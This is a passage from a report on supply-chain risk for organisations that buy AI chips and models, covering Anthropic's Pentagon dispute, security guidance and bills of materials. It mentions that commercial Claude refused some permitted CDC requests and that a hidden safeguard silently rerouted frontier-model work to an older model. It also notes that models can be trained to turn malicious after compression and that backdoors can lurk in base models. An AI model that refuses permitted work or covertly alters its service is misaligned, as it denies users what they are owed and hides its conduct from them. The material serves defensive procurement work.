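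The requirement is still vague. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a deadline nor the method for checking locations during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties. The software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on NVIDIA's two newest generations. On Hopper chips, which include the H20, it collects readings without this confirmation.

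This case shows how commercial and political pressure can turn an optional feature into a condition of doing business. It does not confirm China's accusation that the H20 had hidden functions, because Fleet Intelligence is public and the customer installs it.

A government can also restrict a chip by law after its sale, without any technology in the chip, and a buyer who worries only about kill switches would overlook this. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, a data centre may need a licence before it starts using its existing chips to supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters in China.

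### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War began over openly stated limits on use. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security customers, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance.

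On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also barred contractors from using those products in work for the department.

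The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations, and later explained that the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called for permission in real time. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael named no step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

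A military buyer has good reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that operational uncertainty arises whenever a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the appeals hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

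### Why two courts reached different results

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
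| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

The California court looked closely at what Anthropic could do to a model after supplying it. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems, or see the department's prompts. To change Claude, it has to supply a new model, which cloud companies and the department test before approving it for use. The limits on surveillance and weapons were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

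The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. The court found that the government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage and had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's own conduct also weakened its case. It had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

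The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic without requiring an adversary or a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's majority opinion, which says the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority held that Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude not to do certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

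Anthropic said it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". This reply is the most useful part of the ruling for other buyers, because a customer can refuse an update but will eventually need a newer model, and the developer decides how that model behaves.

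Judge Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious acts, Henderson read the word as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation, which would not include a company openly enforcing limits in its contract. Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading is so broad that it cannot by itself help a buyer choose between suppliers. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in National Law Review, points out that the reading could cover any online service that can cut off a customer for not paying, and any developer that can issue updates. Most of the parties on an operator's list would then be supply-chain risks.

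Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

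### Comparing the two suppliers

| | NVIDIA's exported chips | Claude on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can change drivers and firmware through updates, and estimate location where its software is running | Cannot reach a deployed model, but decides how the next version behaves |
| Intent | Opposes kill switches, but requires some customers to accept tracking | Openly refuses two uses |
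| Legal compulsion | US export rules already bind it, and Congress is close to adding location checks | The US government threatened to force it to supply Claude without limits |
| Evidence of use | Open location tracking, but no known remote shutdown | No known sabotage or shutdown |

China feared that an American supplier would obey the US government, while the Pentagon feared that one would not. A private buyer may face either problem and should decide which would hurt it more.

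The record on Claude Gov also does not apply to Anthropic's hosted service, where the company has far more control. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic agreed to make a hidden safeguard in its Claude Fable 5 model visible to users. Fortune (2026) reports that requests flagged as work on building frontier models would from then on visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The second case gives some support to the government's worry about undisclosed restrictions, though neither case was sabotage. Customers of the hosted service should give that worry more weight than the Pentagon's case alone would suggest.

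### What a buyer can do, and what it costs

A host cannot take a model away from a buyer that runs it locally because, as Anthropic notes, nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them. To run a model locally, the insurer would have to pay for the server and give up models whose developers keep the weights private. It would still depend on the company that designed the accelerators.

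Blocking outbound connections limits that designer's power. If the server can exchange messages only with the insurer's own computers, it cannot report its location or receive a shutdown command over the internet, though a timer built into the chip would still work. The insurer would lose remote support and would have to download drivers and attestation records on another machine. A neocloud that has to run Fleet Intelligence cannot block every connection, but it can read the open-source code and allow connections only to NVIDIA's service. A blocked location check could lead to a report to the US government under the Chip Security Act, and the chip might not run at all under Foster's licensing plan.

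A supplier cannot change a product on its own if the buyer must approve each update. The Pentagon had this protection with Claude Gov because every new model went through outside tests first. Reviewing updates takes staff time and delays security fixes, and testers can miss a restriction they did not think to look for. Choosing a fixed version of a hosted model gives only part of this protection.

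A second supplier helps most when the first refuses to serve the buyer, or when a government forbids it to. Suppose the insurer writes 1,000 letters a day with a hosted model, and an employee needs 20 minutes to write one by hand. Losing the model would create 333 hours of extra work a day, enough for about 42 full-time employees. If finding and testing a replacement took a month, the extra work would cost far more than keeping a tested alternative ready. Keeping one ready mostly means maintaining and testing prompts for two models.

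The second supplier should not be subject to the same pressure as the first. Using two American developers would protect a European insurer if one changed its policy, but not if a US order covered both. Stockopedia's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* raises the fear that even close allies such as the United Kingdom could lose access to American models. A supplier from another country reduces that risk but is subject to that country's laws.

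Excluding a supplier is the most drastic choice, and it is hard to carry out. Claude may be inside another company's software, so the Pentagon's contractors have to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid working out what the ban covers.

The United States is also excluding suppliers because of their ties to a foreign government, without needing evidence about a particular chip. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* describes a rule proposed in February 2026 that would keep chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, out of federal purchases, however small. The rule rests on a judgement about whether a government could legally compel these suppliers to act. Buyers would not have to inspect chips, but sellers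 would have to find out who made the minor parts in their products, and the ban would exclude harmless chips along with any dangerous ones.

A buyer that replaces one supplier with another should ask the new supplier the same four questions. If the government was right to concede that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models, replacing it with one of them would not reduce the technical risk. Switching does resolve a disagreement over permitted uses if the new supplier accepts the disputed uses. But the Pentagon could have done that by buying a different model, as the California court said it was free to do, without also banning Claude from its contractors' work.

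## Setting requirements for suppliers and checking their evidence

Most checks on chips, firmware, packages and models need something from the supplier, such as a signature, reference values or a change log. Official guidance suggests what buyers should ask for. The law requires suppliers to provide a little of this, and buyers have to get the rest by contract.

### The joint guidance of eight countries

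New Zealand's NCSC issued joint guidance with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components. The table lists the main measures in the March 2026 version.

| Component | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Data | Use reputable sources, test outside data on an isolated system, check hashes and signatures, remove personal details |
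| Models | Choose file formats that cannot run code, test each version, keep a register of approved versions |
| Software | Scan packages for malware, check signatures or provenance, keep a bill of materials, install patches |
| Infrastructure | Put management functions on a separate network with its own logins and logs |
| Hardware | Accept only signed drivers and firmware, and have the machine verify its firmware when it starts |
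| Third-party services | Assess the provider's security, and use the contract to limit its use of customer data, secure audit rights and plan for interruptions |

The guidance is voluntary. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt after assessing its own risks.

Some of the advice on models is too optimistic. The guidance suggests that users could rebuild a model from its published components and compare hashes, but training normally produces different weights on each run. It also recommends compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt anything hidden in the weights. This may destroy hidden malware, but an attacker can train a model to become malicious once someone compresses it. An operator that follows this advice should retest the model afterwards.

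### SP 800-161 and the SL5 standard

SP 800-161, from the US standards institute NIST, is a more detailed guide to supply chain security for technology in general. One of its controls, SR-13, calls for an inventory of direct suppliers that records each supplier's contract and products, the systems that use them, and how critical they are. For the insurer's own server, this inventory would include the company that sold the machine but could omit AMI, which may have written the BMC firmware. The insurer can use the criticality ratings, but it still needs the longer list of parties who can change the system.

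Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply SP 800-161 to leading AI developers. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft asks a developer to:

- pass its security requirements on to subcontractors, and investigate its suppliers' own suppliers and the companies that supply those in turn;
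- test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they keep the host out of their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware;
- inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests;
- encrypt connections between sites with two devices in a row, from different suppliers.

Current accelerators do not meet the whole standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation depends partly on the main processor, and commercial designs do not aim to stop physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so developers have to press chip companies for them early in the design process. An insurer lacks that influence, but it could repeat the test for unsigned firmware, which does not damage the chip. The test would reveal a protection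 left switched off, but not a hardware Trojan.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if the manufacturer sells it in the EU. It takes effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess compliance |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
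| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including security requirements and bills of materials |

A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the reporting duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. From December 2027, the duty will also apply to organisations that look after open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for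 actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

These reporting rules set no deadline for fixing a vulnerability. In a case like the AMI flaw of 2025, a manufacturer would have had to give warning only once it knew of an attack. If it had learned of the attack when CISA did, the warning would have come more than three months after AMI's patch. From December 2027, manufacturers must also repair vulnerabilities "without delay", which is open to interpretation.

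Manufacturers will also have to draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies, according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu. A list of only those dependencies would omit more than half of the packages in the 48-project stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, because most dependencies are indirect. *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains that manufacturers need not publish the list, though the authorities can request it, so a buyer that wants the list should ask for it in the contract.

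Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says manufacturers must assess the components they buy and may pass security duties on to their suppliers. This could help an operator that has no direct contract with a firmware supplier. Most of the Act does not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to a hosted model, because it does not necessarily cover software that users only access remotely, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026). The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that stricter duties for high-risk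 uses, such as pricing life and health insurance, start in December 2027.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and include that framework in its contracts. The framework must cover risks such as poisoned data and counterfeit parts. A private buyer benefits only if a supplier follows the same practices for its other customers.

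### A sample bill of materials

A bill of materials helps an operator find out quickly whether it uses a faulty component. When LiteLLM announced that version 1.107.0 was malicious, an operator with up-to-date bills of materials could have started by searching them for that version. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends recording the version, origin and hash of each data source, how the developer processed the data, and where any earlier model came from.

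Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a small open-weight model to sort incoming letters. Its entry might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | letter-sorter, version 1.2 |
| Weights | SHA-256 `9f2c…41d7` |
| Base model | example-lab/base-8b, commit `3ab1…70fe`, weights SHA-256 `c05e…8b12` |
| Changes to the base | Fine-tuned, then compressed to 8 bits per weight |
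| Dataset | 12,000 customer letters, version 4, names removed, SHA-256 `71aa…e903` |
| Training code | train-sorter repository, commit `d84f…26c5` |
| Known limits | English only; no tests on handwritten letters |

If researchers find a backdoor in that version of the base model, the insurer can search all its lists for `c05e…8b12`. The dataset's hash lets an auditor confirm later that a file is the one on the list, but it does not prove that the insurer trained the model on that file.

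### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most software bills of materials use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they and others extended SPDX to cover AI. The group of more than 90 people considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36, preferring a small set that projects could easily fill in.

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
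|---|---|---|
| Developed by | The Linux Foundation | OWASP, a software security organisation |
| Usually preferred for | Licences, provenance and governance | Tracking vulnerabilities and automating security checks |
| AI content | Separate sections for models and datasets since April 2024 | Model components with fields for datasets and limitations |

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that, as of October 2025, SPDX 3.0 matched more of the fields that matter to security than CycloneDX 1.6 did. Neither had dedicated fields for whether a file is safe to load, how a model was compressed, or which tests were run on it. The insurer would have to record the sample entry's compression step in a general-purpose field, where other companies' software might not look for it.

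The choice between CycloneDX and SPDX matters less than whether the operator's tools can read the file. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites evidence that the two formats can describe the same component differently, so converting a list may lose or change information. An operator should probably ask for CycloneDX if it mainly wants to search for vulnerable packages, and SPDX if it mainly wants to trace data and licences.

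### How complete the lists are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool read each model's public page, generated a bill of materials from it, and scored the result out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

Even those scores are generous. Every list got 20 points for containing the basic fields that make the file valid. The information a security reviewer needs was much scarcer:

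| Information | Share of lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. No list included the model's intended use, although model pages often do, so the tool probably failed to extract it. The study also measured what a tool could gather from public pages, and a developer could supply a much better list.

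*AIBoMGen* (2026) proposes that the training system itself create and sign the list while it trains the model. This would make the list harder to falsify afterwards, but a buyer would still have to trust whoever runs the training system.

Operators also need something to check a complete list against. For ordinary packages, they can look up each version in public databases of known vulnerabilities. Oxford's GCSCC interviewed people behind the main bill-of-materials initiatives, and its *AI Supply Chain* identifies the lack of a comparable global database for AI as a main challenge. Its preliminary conclusion is that bills of materials are "necessary but not sufficient".

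### Tracing merged and distilled models

The sample model has one base model, but many models have several parents. A developer can merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging, or distil a model by training a smaller one to imitate it. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a merged model inherits from every source, and a distilled one inherits from both the larger model and the data used for the imitation. The leading provenance formats are designed for a single parent and a process that always gives the same result. Bills of materials describe individual models but do not connect them into a family tree.

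Suppose one company merges models A and B, another distils the result into model C, and the insurer downloads C. If researchers then find a backdoor in B, the insurer can learn that C derives from B only if both companies recorded their sources. The insurer would still have to test C, because a backdoor may not survive merging and distillation.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could do this automatically, because no software connected the dataset to all the models derived from it.

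Hugging Face has a field where developers can name a model's base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who publish models and people who reuse them both ranked undocumented base models among the worst obstacles to tracing a model's origin.

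Researchers can recover some information about a model's origins from its weights. *modelDNA* compares samples of two models' weights to judge whether they are related, and can estimate the proportions in a merged model. Its developers designed it cautiously because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed connection. Better formats for recording a model's origins would not be enough, since developers may want to conceal them to protect trade secrets or avoid legal liability. A buyer should ask for the name and hash of every parent model, and test more thoroughly if the supplier refuses.

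### A table for judging suppliers' claims

Someone reviewing an assurance claim should ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. A provenance record can look perfect even if the package contains malware, as happened with TanStack.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip:** "The foundry followed our design" | An outside laboratory's comparison of sample chips with the layout, and records of who handled the layout file | The inspected chips matched the layout, as far as the images could show | Trojans in the design, look-alike cells and chips that nobody inspected |
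| **Server firmware:** "The server runs genuine, current firmware" | A fresh attestation report, the maker's reference values and the latest bulletin for that exact board | The measured firmware matches a version the maker released, if the root of trust is sound | Unknown flaws, parts that the report does not measure and malicious code in the maker's build |
| **Package:** "We built this from our public source" | A provenance record with the exact repository and release process, and an outside review of how the builder isolates builds | The expected process produced this file | Malicious code in the source or inside the release process |
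| **Model file:** "These are our weights, trained on this data" | The developer's signature on every file, and a bill of materials with all parent models and datasets | The developer approved these files and made a statement about their origin | Whether the statement is true, and any hidden behaviour |
| **Hosted model:** "This name always refers to the same model" | Written terms, a dated change log and attestation if available, plus the buyer's own test results | The provider made a commitment, and the service passed the buyer's tests on certain dates | Changes to routers and filters, and substitutions too small for the tests to detect |

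All evidence should identify the exact product being sold. A certificate for a family of servers would not have revealed that the root of trust was off on one Supermicro board. The evidence should also be dated and name whoever did the test, because a supplier's own test deserves less weight than an outsider's.

The reviewer can then check a small part of the evidence directly. Suppose a supplier provides a list of 400 packages, and a fifth of the entries are wrong. If the reviewer picks ten at random and compares them with what is on the server, the chance of finding at least one error is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Finding one is a good reason to check more of the list, though it doesn't show how many other entries are wrong. The reviewer should also look for packages on the server that are missing from the list, since checking a sample of its entries cannot reveal an omission.

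### Turning the gaps into contract terms

A contract can cover some of what the evidence does not settle. The table compares what the insurer wants from the provider of its hosted model with what a small customer can probably get from a large provider.

| Term | What the insurer would like | What it can probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of new versions, and same-day notice of changes to the system prompt, filters or numerical precision | A public change log and notice of retirements |
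| Version retention | Each version stays available for a year after its replacement appears | The provider's standard notice period, such as OpenAI's six months for most models |
| Incident reporting | A warning within 24 hours of discovering a fault or intrusion, and details within 72 | A status page and any notice the law requires |
| Audit rights | A visit by the insurer's own auditor | A report by the provider's outside auditor |
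| Named sub-suppliers | A list of every company that can change the service, and a right to object to new ones | A list of companies that process customer data |

Anthropic took five weeks to give customers dates for the first of its 2025 faults. A contract that required suppliers to report only intrusions would miss important failures like these, so the insurer's preferred clause covers anything that seriously degrades the AI system's replies.

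With small changes, the same terms suit a server. The maker would name the board's designer, its manufacturer and the author of the BMC firmware, and announce any move to another factory. Version retention would mean supplying security updates for an agreed number of years. The insurer could also require the maker to release an update within 30 days of a firmware supplier's patch. Lenovo took 37 days to pass on AMI's fix, so it would have missed that deadline.

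A small customer such as the insurer has little hope of changing a large provider's standard contract. It can compare several providers' terms before buying, or buy through a cloud company that has already negotiated better ones. It has more influence with the small software firm that builds its letter-drafting tool, and can require that firm to pass on every notice from the model's provider. It can also ask for the right to cancel without penalty after a major change. A confident provider gives up little by agreeing to this, and the right is more useful to the insurer than an audit right it cannot afford to exercise.

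Cesarano and Monperrus go further, proposing negotiated contracts that tie each model version to a cryptographic record of what the provider is serving. Only a very large customer is likely to get such a contract soon. Without one, the insurer may struggle to prove that a provider changed something without notice, and the insurer's main evidence would be the saved replies from its regression tests.

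### Whether paperwork replaces checking

Requirements like these can make security worse if staff spend their time collecting certificates and nobody examines the product. Suppliers soon learn which fields they have to fill in, as the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face show, and complete paperwork can make managers more confident in a system than they should be. A small operator with one security specialist might be better off having that person spend the week testing its model and installing firmware updates.

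The objection holds for documents that nobody can test. But many technical checks depend on documents. A hash is useless without a trusted value to compare it with, and an operator cannot recognise outdated firmware without the maker's list of versions. Contracts also give a supplier a reason to report problems that no outside test would reveal. The insurer can limit the paperwork by asking only for documents that a named employee will compare with the product or use during an incident. That would include a bill of materials that someone searches whenever a supplier announces a malicious release, but not a 200-question security questionnaire that is filed unread.
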